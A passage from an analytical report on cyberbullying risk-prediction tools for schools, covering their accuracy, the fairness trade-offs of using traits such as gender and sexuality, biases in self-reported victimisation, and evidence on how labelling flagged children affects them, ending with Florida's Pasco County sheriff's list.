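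The regression apparently classified real pupils, while the trees classified a mixture of real and invented ones, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.67 is hard to interpret. The regression performed poorly. It was right about 2.5 percentage points more often than a rule that labelled every pupil a victim, and by the same arithmetic it wrongly flagged nearly three quarters of the pupils who reported no bullying.

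Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's random forest had a related problem, because they trained it on three quarters of their sample, with extra copies of the victims, and then tested it on the whole sample, including the pupils used for training. Its AUC was 0.83, compared with 0.76 for their logistic regression. Another version of the forest, trained on fewer pupils because the team dropped non-victims to balance the groups, also reached 0.76. The extra 0.07 may therefore come partly from the first forest having memorised pupils in its training data. Even with this advantage, its published accuracy and correlation imply that it identified about 64% of the victims and that fewer than half of the pupils it flagged were victims.

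*Predicting mental health risk in adolescents using interpretable machine learning* makes a fair comparison of several models, though for mental health rather than bullying. It tested them all on the same pupils, none of whom were in the training data. Boosted trees had an AUC of 0.806, logistic regression 0.805 and a random forest 0.793. If the same holds for cyberbullying surveys, a weighted sum of answers, which parents and teachers can inspect, would predict about as well as a model that nobody can interpret.

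### One questionnaire, one set of schools

Of the models with reported performance, only Qiu and colleagues' clearly used predictors measured before the outcome. Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's pupils answered all the questions in one sitting. The strongest predictor in their model was being bullied on school property, which was associated with 3.58 times the odds of being cyberbullied. The same classmates may often be responsible for both, in which case the model is using one part of a bullying campaign to identify another.

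The model of bully-victims by Ma and colleagues, which also came from a single questionnaire, has an AUC of 0.82. Its predicted probabilities differed from the actual rates by 0.01 on average, about a third of the overall rate, since only 2.9% of the pupils were bully-victims.

When a model includes many answers together, some can also have unexpected associations with cyberbullying. In Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's model, the odds of reporting cyberbullying were lower for pupils with no close friends (0.65 times those of other pupils) and for pupils who had used illegal drugs (0.73 times). BullyBlocker, by contrast, raises a child's rank for substance use. The drug result may come from adjusting for drinking and the other 24 factors, and pupils without friends may have fewer people online who could hurt them. A designer who relies on one study to decide whether a trait raises or lowers risk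 could find the opposite in another.

A model also learns patterns specific to the schools in its training data. Classmates share teachers, group chats and sometimes bullies, so a test on other pupils from the same classes is easier than a test in a new school. Qiu and colleagues randomly split their pupils four to one for training and testing, and did not hold back any of the 15 schools. Ma and colleagues resampled the pupils they already had. Vieira Braga and Tyrrell pooled data from all four countries for training, although the victimisation rate in their samples ranged from 12% in Panama to 21% in Argentina.

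Qiu and colleagues also predicted a different outcome, school bullying of any kind. In their sample, about 70% of boys and 60% of girls were victims. These figures correct the published table, which seems to have the percentages under the wrong headings. A cyberbullying tool that used their model would focus more on boys, although most meta-analyses of cyberbullying find slightly more victims among girls.

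The data for a proper test already exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning and Criminological Theories* applied random forests to four rounds of an international school survey, covering about 40 countries from 2001 to 2014. With such data, a team could train a model on some countries and test it on the rest, or train it on one round and test it on the next.

Tests on survey data also cannot show how honestly pupils would answer in real use. Vieira Braga and Tyrrell imagine a school asking pupils the 12 questions that were most useful to their model. The questions cover suicidal thoughts, alcohol, drugs and whether the pupil has had sex. Pupils who answer honestly in a research survey may not do so on a form that goes to their head of year, which would make the model less accurate.

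### How many flags would be right

As a generous example, suppose that 150 of a school's 1,000 pupils are victims, and that a model correctly identifies 80% of the victims and 80% of the other pupils. It would flag 120 victims and 170 other pupils, so about 41% of its flags would be right. It would miss 30 victims.

Correctly identifying 80% of victims and 80% of other pupils requires an AUC of about 0.88, if the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of the same width. None of the survey models has been shown to reach this accuracy on pupils whose data were not used to build it. The table applies the same assumption to the two logistic regressions, with the threshold set so that each model is equally accurate for both groups.

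| | AUC | Victims flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The generous example | 0.88 | 120 | 170 | 41% |
| As good as Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's regression | 0.76 | 104 | 264 | 28% |
| As good as Qiu and colleagues' regression | 0.67 | 93 | 323 | 22% |

In a school of 1,000 pupils with 150 victims, the weakest model would flag more than 400 pupils and miss 57 of the victims. If the school picked pupils at random, 15% of them would be victims.

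The accuracy of a model's flags depends as much on how common cyberbullying is as on the model. The systematic review of 76 longitudinal studies found rates of victimisation from 1.9% to 84%, depending on the sample and the questions. If a model correctly classified 80% of victims and 80% of non-victims, about 7% of the pupils it flagged would be victims at the lowest rate and 95% at the highest. At 84%, a school would have little need for a model, because most pupils would be victims. The same model can therefore do well in a study that counts any unkind message in a year and badly in a school that wants to find pupils in serious trouble.

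### What the other traits add to past victimisation

BullyBlocker gives past bullying the most weight, and the correlations support that choice. It is less clear whether gender, age, ethnicity or low self-esteem improve the prediction once an adult knows that a child has been bullied before. To find out, researchers would have to compare how well later cyberbullying is predicted by a model that uses past victimisation alone and by one that adds the other traits. Qiu and colleagues could not make this comparison because they had not asked pupils about earlier victimisation.

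Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's regression gives a partial answer because it estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant. With bullying at school in the model, age made no detectable difference, but girls' odds of reporting cyberbullying were still about 1.75 times those of boys. This gap is larger than the umbrella review's median implies. Some of it could reflect girls' greater readiness to report, which the next section discusses.

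The median correlations allow a rough estimate of how much the other traits add to past bullying as a predictor. If past bullying correlates with cyberbullying at 0.25, it accounts for about 6.3% of the variation. Adding age, gender and minority status raises this to 7.0%, if those traits are unrelated to past bullying and to each other. Adding internalising problems raises it to about 7.8%, assuming they correlate with past bullying at 0.25. The AUC would rise from about 0.70 with past bullying alone to 0.72 with all the traits.

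These figures are too crude to settle the matter, because the median of 0.25 covers several peer factors, not only past bullying. A model might also predict better by combining factors, for instance if anxiety raised the risk only in a hostile class. Qiu and colleagues did not examine how their factors interact and recommend that future studies do so.

A school could also do without a model and follow up every pupil with a history of in-person bullying. If a fifth of its 1,000 pupils have one, it would talk to 200 pupils, of whom about 66 would be victims of cyberbullying. On the bell-curve assumption, if the school used a model as good as Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's regression, the 200 pupils with the highest scores would include about 72 victims. To find those six extra victims, the school would have to ask every pupil 26 sensitive questions.

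This simple rule works only if adults know about the earlier bullying, and in the NCES survey they heard about fewer than half of the cases that happened only in person. It also misses the other 84 victims. Traits might be most useful for finding them, since they have no record of earlier bullying.

They would not find many. Suppose that a quarter of the 800 pupils without a history of bullying are anxious or depressed, and that the median correlation of 0.15 holds among them. About 37 of those 200 pupils (18%) would be victims, compared with 8% of the rest. That difference could help a counsellor who is already seeing an anxious pupil decide whether to ask about her phone. But it is a weak reason to put 200 names on a list, because more than four in five of those pupils would not be victims.

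Gender would be an even weaker predictor. By the same reasoning, with a correlation of 0.04, about 12% of the girls and 9% of the boys without a history of bullying would be victims.

It may be more useful to predict which victims will continue to be victimised. Wen, Tang and colleagues argue that programmes for whole groups often fail some victims because victimisation develops differently from one pupil to another. They surveyed 1,549 Chinese pupils three times between 2019 and 2021, grouped them by how their victimisation changed, and used machine learning to predict which group a pupil would belong to. With such predictions, a school could give more of a counsellor's time to current victims who were likely to remain victims, and it would be choosing among pupils who already needed help.

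## Whether risk profiles treat groups of children fairly

The accuracy figures so far are averages over all the pupils in a study. A score that works tolerably on average may still be wrong more often about boys than about girls, or about Black pupils than about white ones. The makers of a score have to decide whether it may use protected traits (those such as gender, race or sexual orientation, on which the law commonly restricts discrimination). They also have to check whether its errors fall evenly across groups, and whether their data capture cyberbullying equally well in every group. Removing gender from a score can leave the errors as uneven as before, or make them more uneven.

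### Protected traits as inputs

BullyBlocker adds points for being a girl, for being LGBTQ and for being non-white or Hispanic. People who build early warning systems for student dropout have argued about such inputs for more than a decade. *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2023) concludes that developers should use demographic data to check whether a model is fair, but not as an input to its predictions.

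One practical argument for leaving demographic traits out of a risk model is that teachers can do something about a pupil's absences but can't act on a pupil's race. Adding such a trait can also reduce the weight the model gives to more useful inputs that overlap with it. In some commercial systems, a single demographic variable accounted for over a quarter of the predictive power. A cyberbullying model that included sexual orientation might give less weight to homophobic insults in the corridor, which a teacher could stop. If the school did stop the insults, the model would keep flagging gay pupils until someone retrained it.

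Bias in the data is another reason. Baker and colleagues describe a study in which a model predicted course grades better once it included students' race, a trait the researchers left unnamed in their paper but revealed at a conference. Among students with the same assignment marks and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group received lower grades. The model had probably learned from biased grading, and giving its predictions to the same instructors might have confirmed their beliefs.

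Traits can also make a score too low. A white boy from a wealthy family may be failing his classes and still get a low risk score because boys like him usually graduate. Likewise, the white 17-year-old in the BullyBlocker example could never reach "severe" however many people abused him. The categories are also crude. "Asian" in Britain covers families from China, India and Pakistan, whose histories there differ greatly, and BullyBlocker's "non-white or Hispanic" is broader still.

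The main argument against leaving a trait out is that doing so can make predictions worse for one group. In Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's regression, girls' odds of reporting cyberbullying were about 1.75 times those of boys who gave the same answers to the other questions. If a boy with certain answers has a 20% risk, a girl with the same answers has about a 30% risk. A model without gender would give both of them about 25%, which is too high for him and too low for her.

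Leaving out traits such as gender can make risk scores less accurate for one group even when overall accuracy barely changes. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) compared two models of loan repayment, one with estimates of borrowers' race and gender and one without. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.667 and 0.665, but the model without those traits gave accurate scores for men and slightly overestimated women's risk of not repaying.

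In education the evidence is mixed. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used records of 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students at an American university. They trained models with and without four traits (gender, ethnic minority status, financial need and being the first in the family to attend college) on earlier intakes, then tested them on students who entered in 2018. Including the traits did not change overall performance and made the predictions only marginally fairer. The researchers still recommended including the traits, partly because leaving them out could be seen as a "colorblind" stance that keeps existing inequalities in place.

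Baker and colleagues reply that naming race as a risk factor can have the same effect, since staff may attribute the risk to a group's culture and stop examining what the school does. They also point out that Yu and colleagues had many other variables, including first-term grades, while an earlier study that found a clear benefit from including race had fewer. This suggests that including a trait such as race helps most when a model has little other data about a child. Information about the child's surroundings may be one substitute for such traits. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) cites research on Wisconsin's public schools in which models based on pupils' communities, without race or gender, predicted as well as models based on individuals.

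Baker and colleagues have the better case against using traits such as gender in a cyberbullying score that prompts an adult to read messages or restrict an account. The median correlation between being a girl and being a victim is only 0.04, so a score without gender loses little accuracy. Sexual orientation is harder to leave out because its link with victimisation is probably stronger. Baker and colleagues accept that using traits does less harm where the stakes are low or the person affected makes the final choice. An example is showing the relevant helplines first to an LGBTQ teenager who is looking for one herself.

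### Traits that other inputs reveal

Even if a form leaves out a trait, other answers can still reflect it. *State-level population estimates of sexual minority adolescents in the United States* used survey answers to estimate how many adolescents in each of 47 states were lesbian, gay or bisexual. In that study, some of the answers most closely related to sexual orientation concerned suicidal thoughts, mental health, substance use and violent victimisation. BullyBlocker's parent survey covers similar topics, so even if its makers dropped sexual orientation, gay children would still tend to score higher.

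Whether that is a problem depends on why the input predicts the outcome. Baker and colleagues distinguish proxy variables, which predict an outcome only because they stand in for a trait, from mediating variables, which matter in their own right. In their example, a government once gave cheese to all poor families and no one else. Receiving the cheese would predict dropping out of school exactly as well as poverty does, so a model that used cheese instead of poverty would make the same predictions. Absence from school, by contrast, is a mediating variable. Poverty can cause it, but pupils who miss a lot of school are more likely to drop out whether or not they are poor.

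Past bullying is mostly a mediating variable, since it is also associated with later cyberbullying among heterosexual pupils. A list of the LGBTQ accounts a boy follows would mostly be a proxy for sexual orientation. Makers can test a doubtful input by checking whether it still predicts cyberbullying within one group, such as heterosexual pupils. This test requires data on pupils' sexual orientation, so a team that refuses to collect it cannot use the test to find proxies.

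School discipline can reflect a school's bias as well as a child's behaviour. Baker and colleagues cite evidence that some American administrators punish Black pupils more often than white pupils for the same behaviour. BullyBlocker's race factor adds at most 0.6 points to a child's rank, whereas the factor that covers disciplinary trouble and substance use adds up to 6. A Black pupil at a school that punishes unevenly could therefore gain more points from the school's bias than from the race factor.

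### Why errors cannot be even in every sense

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examines a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were right about equally often for both groups.

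Both claims were true because they used different definitions of fairness. The company's standard was equal precision, which Chouldechova calls predictive parity. Under this standard, flagged people are equally likely to reoffend whichever group they belong to. ProPublica's standard was equal error rates. Under this one, people who will not reoffend are equally likely to be wrongly flagged in each group, and people who will reoffend are equally likely to be missed. Chouldechova proved that an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when the outcome is more common in one group. In her data, 51% of Black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants.

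Suppose that 30% of pupils in one group of 1,000 are victims of cyberbullying, compared with 12% in another group of the same size. Suppose also that in both groups the score finds 60% of the victims, and half of the pupils it flags are victims.

| | Group with the 30% rate | Group with the 12% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 300 | 120 |
| Victims flagged | 180 | 72 |
| Other pupils flagged | 180 | 72 |
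| Other pupils in total | 700 | 880 |
| Share of other pupils wrongly flagged | 26% | 8% |

If half the flags are right, there must be one false flag for every correct one. The group with more victims has more correct flags, so it also has more false ones, and fewer pupils to share them. In general:

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

Here p is the base rate, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the number of victims per non-victim. Multiplying this by sensitivity gives the number of correct flags per non-victim. The fraction (1 − precision) ÷ precision is the number of false flags per correct flag. If precision and sensitivity are the same in both groups, the false-positive rate can differ between them only if p does.

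If a school required equal precision and also held false flags to 8% in both groups, it would find only about 57 of the 300 victims in the group with more victims, instead of 180.

How much this matters depends on the gap between the groups' base rates. In the World Health Organization survey, 16% of girls and 15% of boys had experienced cyberbullying. With the same precision and sensitivity as above, the false-positive rates would be about 11.4% for girls and 10.6% for boys, a difference hardly anyone would notice. If 20% of gay, lesbian and bisexual pupils and 10% of other pupils were victims, the false-positive rates would be 15% and about 7%.

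In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for the scores, before anyone sets a threshold. Their fairness conditions require scores to be calibrated in each group, so that among children with a score of 20%, one in five is a victim. Victims must also have the same average score in both groups, and so must non-victims.

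If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p × *y* + (1 − p) × *x* = p, where *y* is the average score of victims and *x* that of non-victims. Rearranged, this becomes *x* = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − *y*). Two groups with different base rates can therefore have the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, meaning the score is never wrong. The proof holds however the scores are produced, so it also applies to a teacher who estimates each pupil's risk in her head.

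### One threshold for everyone

Schools would normally flag every pupil above a certain score, and then all the error rates differ at once. Suppose a calibrated score separates victims from other pupils as well as Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's regression did, with an AUC of 0.76 within each group, and that the school flags anyone whose risk is 25% or more. On the bell-curve assumption used earlier, the results for the two groups of 1,000 would be:

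| | Group with the 30% rate | Group with the 12% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Victims flagged | 232 of 300 (77%) | 42 of 120 (35%) |
| Other pupils flagged | 281 of 700 (40%) | 72 of 880 (8%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 45% | 37% |

Pupils in the group with the higher rate of victimisation are wrongly flagged much more often, while victims in the other group are much more likely to be missed. This happens even though nobody has built a prejudice into the score, which ranks pupils equally well within each group and gives accurate probabilities.

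The school could lower the threshold for the second group to about 10%. In both groups, it would then find 77% of the victims and wrongly flag 40% of the other pupils, but only about 21% of the flags in the second group would be right. Chouldechova thinks letting precision differ in this way may be the best option in some cases. But the school would treat two pupils with the same 15% risk differently because of their group, and it would need to record each pupil's group to do so.

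McConvey and colleagues tested six adjustments of this general kind, which change a model's output without altering the model. Colleges that buy a warning system from a company can often do little else. When tested on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, the adjustments moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the gaps between groups. Two of them favoured groups that were already doing well, because the team's versions treated small groups as disadvantaged and some were not. McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" for cases in which the groups' figures on the college's dashboard converge while students' experience of the errors stays the same or gets worse. They simulated the constraints at a single college, so other institutions might get different results, but a school that bought a cyberbullying score would have the same few ways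 to adjust it.

### Whether a false flag is a burden or an offer of help

The consequences of a flag determine which group has the stronger complaint. Chouldechova analyses defendants who face harsher penalties if rated high-risk, so a false flag clearly harms them. She notes that some courts use risk scores to decide who gets support, in which case a flag may be a benefit. Baker and colleagues make the same point about predicting school violence. More surveillance of flagged pupils harms innocent pupils in the high-risk group, whereas giving flagged pupils places in an after-school programme means pupils in the low-risk group miss out.

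If the school with one threshold responds to a flag by telling parents to read their child's messages, the first group can complain, because 40% of its non-victims face this intrusion compared with only 8% in the second group. If a flag instead leads to a conversation with a counsellor, the second group can complain, because the score misses 78 of its 120 victims.

*Low-cost and scalable machine learning model for identifying children and adolescents*, a Portuguese study of oral health, shows how a team can settle this in advance. The model selected the 10% of pupils with the highest scores for dental help. Because selection brought help and places were scarce, the researchers compared the share of pupils with poor teeth that the model found in each group, and accepted a ratio between groups of 0.80 to 1.25. In the school above, the ratio would be 0.45 (35% ÷ 77%), well below that range.

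Cyberbullying flags are harder to classify than dental ones. McConvey and colleagues illustrate the problem with two invented students. One is a 19-year-old who is coping well, but a warning system flags her because of her postcode, her funding and being the first in her family to go to college. The adviser's invitation feels to her like a judgement that she does not belong. The other is an international student who is struggling in his third language. Students like him have usually done well, so the system does not flag him, and no adviser contacts him until he fails to register for the next term.

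A pupil flagged as a likely victim may feel as the first student did, even if the counsellor means well. The burden is lighter if she can decline and the school keeps no record of the flag. A school that could promise both could reasonably worry mainly about the victims it misses, but one that planned to inform parents would first need to limit false flags.

*KAISEN* (2026) describes a tool for auditing medical risk models that measures several kinds of fairness together and leaves each hospital to decide which failures are unacceptable. Ideally, a school would make the same decision before seeing which pupils its risk score flags.

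### Who counts as a victim

All of these comparisons assume that the school knows who the victims are, but researchers usually know only which children said they were victims. If boys and girls differ in what they notice, remember or admit, a model trained on their answers will partly predict who reports cyberbullying rather than who experiences it.

Suppose that 20% of both girls and boys are victims, but that 80% of female victims report it on the questionnaire and only 50% of male victims do. The data will show rates of 16% for girls and 10% for boys, and girls will appear to have about 1.7 times the odds of boys. That is close to the 1.75 in Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's regression. Differences in reporting could therefore produce a result like theirs, but girls may really be at greater risk in those countries, and the survey data cannot separate the two explanations.

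An audit using the same answers would not detect the problem. In every 1,000 boys, 100 victims would be recorded as non-victims. The audit would count the model as correct when it left one of these boys unflagged and as wrong when it flagged one.

Boys and girls may answer differently. *Study of the Relationship Between Cyberbullying and Mental Health in Adolescents*, a systematic review, found that girls more often face rumours, exclusion and harassment over private photographs, and report more anxiety and depression. Boys are more often the aggressors, typically through insults and homophobic comments, frequently while gaming, and they tend to report indifference or less distress when they are victims. A boy used to trading insults during games may not count those aimed at him as cyberbullying, and so tick "never". Kasturiratna and colleagues add that younger children may lack the maturity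 to recognise cyberbullying.

Sidera, Serrat and colleagues (2020), in *Bullying in Primary School Children*, asked 4,646 pupils in Catalonia how often specific acts of bullying had happened to them, and also whether they had been victims. For bullying in person, 56.9% of the children who met the criteria for victims did not think of themselves as victims. Boys reported more frequent bullying than girls when asked about acts, but overall, sex made no significant difference to whether children called themselves victims. Children were less likely to see themselves as victims if they had experienced physical attacks or direct insults, and boys experienced more of this direct bullying. Surveys that ask a single question about being bullied may therefore miss more boys.

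Questionnaires that list acts may not measure the same thing in boys and girls. Álvarez-Marín, Pérez-Albéniz and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cyberbullying in Adolescence*, tested a widely used European questionnaire for this property, called measurement invariance, with 1,777 Spanish adolescents. The questions fell into the same two groups for both sexes, victimisation and aggression. The team then tested whether each question was as closely tied to the experience it is meant to measure for boys as for girls. They forced the ties to be equal for both sexes and checked how much worse the model fitted. An index of fit that runs up to 1 fell from 0.96 to 0.83, a drop of 0.13, while the usual tolerance is 0.01. The same total could therefore represent different experiences for a boy and a girl, although the test does not show whose experience it understates.

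Other questionnaires have passed. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Social Media Cyberbullying Victimization Scale*, a study of 883 Chinese college students, the index fell by only 0.001 at the same step. *Developmental pathway from child maltreatment to children's bullying* found that a bullying questionnaire and scales for self-esteem and depression also worked the same way for both sexes. So makers can choose a better questionnaire. But these tests only compare answers with one another, so a questionnaire could pass even if boys understated everything that had happened to them by a similar amount.

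Girls make up about half of the pupils questioned in school surveys. They were 49% of Sidera and colleagues' sample and 54% of Álvarez-Marín and colleagues'. They are more likely to be over-represented among the cases used to train a model to recognise victims. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 433 of the 549 adolescents who had attempted suicide were girls. A model trained on such cases has few examples of boys and may learn signs of distress that are more typical of girls.

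Official records do not solve the problem. Chouldechova warns that her data recorded only the reoffending that was detected, and American police clear only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. *KAISEN* describes a medical algorithm that used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, and so gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill white patients. A model trained on a school's bullying complaints would predict which pupils complain and which complaints staff write down.

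Classmates' accounts are one possible check on self-reports. Sidera and colleagues describe a study in which classmates and teachers identified 22 pupils as victims of bullying, but only seven of those pupils saw themselves that way. Classmates can also miss or misjudge things, especially in private messages, but their errors may differ from the victim's. If a model seemed to work equally well for boys and girls when tested against both self-reports and classmates' accounts, the finding would be much more convincing.

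### What audits have found

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published an audit of a cyberbullying predictor by gender, ethnicity, sexuality or disability. The closest evidence comes from models of young people's mental health, and the results vary.

*Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* (Crowley, Parkin and colleagues, 2025) linked health, education and social care records for 26,820 Welsh children aged 10 to 17 who had been in contact with social services. Its best model, a form of boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.75. In the test data, the model did not identify a single Black child with a recorded mental health problem, a failure that the overall AUC did not show. About nine in ten of the children were white, so the number of Black children with a recorded problem was small, and the true detection rate for them may be above zero.

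The boosted trees and a simpler logistic regression were also both worse at identifying problems in girls than in boys. Boys had a higher recorded rate of problems (21.3% against 18.4%), and when the same threshold is used for everyone, a model tends to miss a smaller share of cases in the group with the higher rate. Cyberbullying models trained on surveys in which girls report more could instead miss more boys. Crowley and colleagues gave extra weight to children with problems when training the regression, and it identified children with and without problems about equally well. It was fairer than the trees by some measures, although its AUC was slightly lower.

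Other audits mainly compare AUCs. *Maltreatment-Exposure Screening and Adolescent Mental Health* tested how well a history of maltreatment identified young people with psychological problems at age 12. *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm* used coded hospital records to detect emergency visits for self-harm, not to forecast them. The study of suicide attempts used a depression questionnaire.

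| What the model identifies | Groups compared | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological problems at 12 | White, Black | 0.84, 0.67 |
| Emergency visits for self-harm | Girls, boys | 0.90, 0.82 |
| Emergency visits for self-harm | Hispanic boys aged 6 to 12 | 0.68 |
| Suicide attempts | White, Black | 0.82, 0.79 |
| Suicide attempts | Girls, boys | 0.79, 0.75 |

The gaps for suicide attempts were not statistically significant, even though girls made up nearly four in five of the cases. So an uneven set of cases does not always produce a model with uneven results. The racial gap in the maltreatment study was significant at age 12 but not in predictions of later problems.

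Two groups can also have similar AUCs when a score works much less well for one of them. In the school with one threshold, the score found 77% of victims in one group and 35% in the other, although both groups had the same AUC. In the maltreatment study, the AUCs for boys and girls were similar, but one version of the score overestimated the risk for boys. Audits that report missed cases are more useful. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025), models used to detect anxiety from children's medical notes missed a share of cases that was on average 5 percentage points higher in the disadvantaged racial group.

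Evidence by sexuality or disability seems to be even scarcer. Crowley and colleagues audited their models only by gender and ethnicity, although physical disability was one of the model's stronger predictors. Small numbers are part of the difficulty. In the American survey used in *An Intersectional Perspective on Cyberbullying*, 1% of pupils said they were transgender, and 22.7% of all pupils had been cyberbullied in the past year. At those rates, a sample the size of Vieira Braga and Tyrrell's would include about 42 transgender pupils, perhaps ten of them victims. If a model identified six of those ten, its true success rate for transgender victims could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

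The American survey covered 444,224 pupils, including 4,269 who were transgender, 8,457 who were gay or lesbian and 28,305 who were bisexual. A team could use these answers to compare missed victims and false flags for each of these groups. A single school, with perhaps ten transgender pupils in a thousand, would have too few to make the comparison and would have to rely on results from the profile's makers.

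## What happens to children after they are flagged

Nobody seems to have followed children flagged by a cyberbullying score to see what happened to them. The nearest evidence comes from research on labels and expectations, from mental-health screening, from two American systems that scored schoolchildren for other purposes, and from trials of anti-bullying programmes.

### Labels and expectations

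Labelling theory is the classic account of how a flag might do harm. In *Social Pathology* (1951), the American sociologist Edwin Lemert called occasional rule-breaking primary deviance. Many people do it, and most stop. Secondary deviance begins when other people's reactions lead someone to build their life and identity around the rule-breaking. Howard Becker argued in *Outsiders* (1963) that a deviant is someone whom others have successfully labelled as one. On this view, a boy who sends one cruel message is not yet a bully, but if his teachers treat him as one and his more careful friends avoid him, he has less to lose by sending another.

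Juvenile justice offers a fairly good test of the effects of labelling, because some authorities have assigned young offenders at random, or nearly so, to formal prosecution or to a milder response such as release or counselling. In 2010, Anthony Petrosino and colleagues combined 29 such trials, covering 7,304 young people. Prosecution did not reduce later offending and on average seemed to increase it slightly. Labelling may be the reason, but prosecution also takes young people out of lessons and introduces them to other offenders. Police already suspected these young people of an offence, whereas a risk profile can flag a child who has done nothing wrong.

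Labels can also affect children by changing what adults expect of them. In an experiment reported in *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968), Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers at a Californian primary school that a new test had identified pupils who were about to "bloom". They had actually chosen these pupils, about a fifth of the school, at random. By the end of the year, the chosen pupils had gained about 12 points on an IQ test and the others about 8. Nearly all of the difference came from the two youngest year groups, and critics doubted that the test was reliable for children of that age.

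Later experiments found smaller effects. Stephen Raudenbush combined 18 experiments in 1984 and found an average effect of about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread). The effect was larger when teachers had known their pupils for a week or two at most, and close to zero when they had known them longer. Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of this research in 2005 and concluded that teachers' expectations do change pupils' results, but usually only a little, and that the effects tend to fade. They thought the effects might be stronger for pupils from stigmatised groups, which would matter for a score that tends to flag gay pupils.

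Researchers in these experiments mostly gave teachers good news about pupils, since it would be wrong to tell them falsely that a child was likely to fail. The evidence on bad news comes mainly from people judging pupils they have never met. *The Influence of Diagnostic Labels on the Evaluation of Students* (Franz and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments in which teachers and others assessed a pupil with or without a label such as a learning disability. The label lowered their assessments by about 0.4 of a standard deviation. A teacher who sees the child every day has more information, so a flag probably has most influence in the first weeks at a new school, which is also when teachers could learn most from it.

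### Stigma in screening and selective programmes

Asking children about their troubles does not seem to harm them. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2005) surveyed 2,342 pupils at six high schools in New York State and asked a random half of them about suicide. Those pupils were no more distressed than the others, either straight afterwards or two days later. Among depressed pupils, those who were asked were if anything less distressed.

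The difficulties start when a school picks out some children for help. Petra Gronholm and colleagues (2018) reviewed interview studies of targeted mental-health support in schools and found that pupils worried that classmates would notice their absence from lessons and tease them. In Wales, Rhiannon Evans and colleagues (2015) talked to secondary pupils selected by their schools for social and emotional skills groups. Some thought their selection meant the school had a low opinion of them, and turned against it. Others enjoyed the reputation and used it to gain standing with their friends.

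It is less clear how common such reactions are. Ronald Rapee and colleagues (2006) compared depression programmes for whole classes with programmes for pupils who already had symptoms. Adolescents reported little stigma in either, though somewhat more in the targeted ones. Lucy Foulkes and Argyris Stringaris (2023) argued that researchers should routinely look for harm from school mental-health programmes, but few trials have measured it.

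Being singled out for help could itself give classmates a reason to bully a child online. If a girl leaves maths every Tuesday to see the counsellor, for example, they may mock her for it in the class chat. A school could reduce this risk by having the counsellor see everyone in the year group for ten minutes, starting with the pupils who have the highest scores. Classmates could then not infer from a visit that she had been flagged. This would take more of the counsellors' time, which the score was meant to save.

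### "Likely victim" and "likely bully"

The two labels can lead adults to make different mistakes. An adult who hears that a girl is a likely victim will probably want to protect her, and may do it by taking away her phone or her privacy. Adolescents already give fear of losing their phones as a reason for not telling adults about cyberbullying, so a father who reacts this way to a score may hear less from his daughter when something does happen. He could instead ask her whether anything is wrong. If she says no and he believes her, the flag has led only to an awkward conversation.

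A boy the school has marked as a likely bully cannot easily clear himself, because the prediction is about what he will do later. Staff who expect trouble from him will notice his sarcasm and overlook the same remark from someone else. In Yixing, three in four pupils who admitted cyberbullying were also victims, so a list of likely bullies would include many victims. They need help at least as much as the rest, and suspicion makes it harder for them to ask for it.

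Even generous help for flagged children can do harm. The Cambridge–Somerville Youth Study, which began in Massachusetts in 1939, matched 506 boys in pairs and gave one boy in each pair years of visits, tutoring and other support, while the other received nothing. Adults had expected some of the boys to become delinquent. When Joan McCord traced them thirty years later, many of those who had received help remembered it warmly. But as a group, they were more likely than their partners to have committed repeated crimes and to show signs of alcoholism, and they tended to die younger. McCord and two colleagues later found most of the harm among boys who had gone to summer camp more than once, and suspected that difficult boys had encouraged one another to misbehave there. A school that puts its likely cyberbullies in a weekly group would run the same risk.

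### Pasco County

In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times revealed that sheriff's deputies in Pasco County, Florida, worked from a list of schoolchildren who their office thought could "fall into a life of crime". The list had 420 names, from middle and high schools with more than 30,000 pupils. The sheriff, Chris Nocco, had 32 deputies in those schools as resource officers, and the school district paid $2.3 million a year for them.

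The office combined three sets of records:

| Source | What it supplied |
|---|---|
| The school district's early warning system | Grades, attendance and behaviour |
| The state's child-welfare database | Abuse, neglect and violence at home |
| The sheriff's own files | Running away, curfew breaches, drugs or alcohol, custody disputes, friendships |

A program then rated each child in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. One D on a report card, three absences in a quarter, having suffered abuse or having a parent go to prison was enough for an "at risk" rating. According to Florida Politics' *Federal investigators to probe Pasco County school policing plan*, the office said it started from some 20,000 pupils whom the school district had flagged, and kept on its final list about 330 who had also had dealings with deputies.

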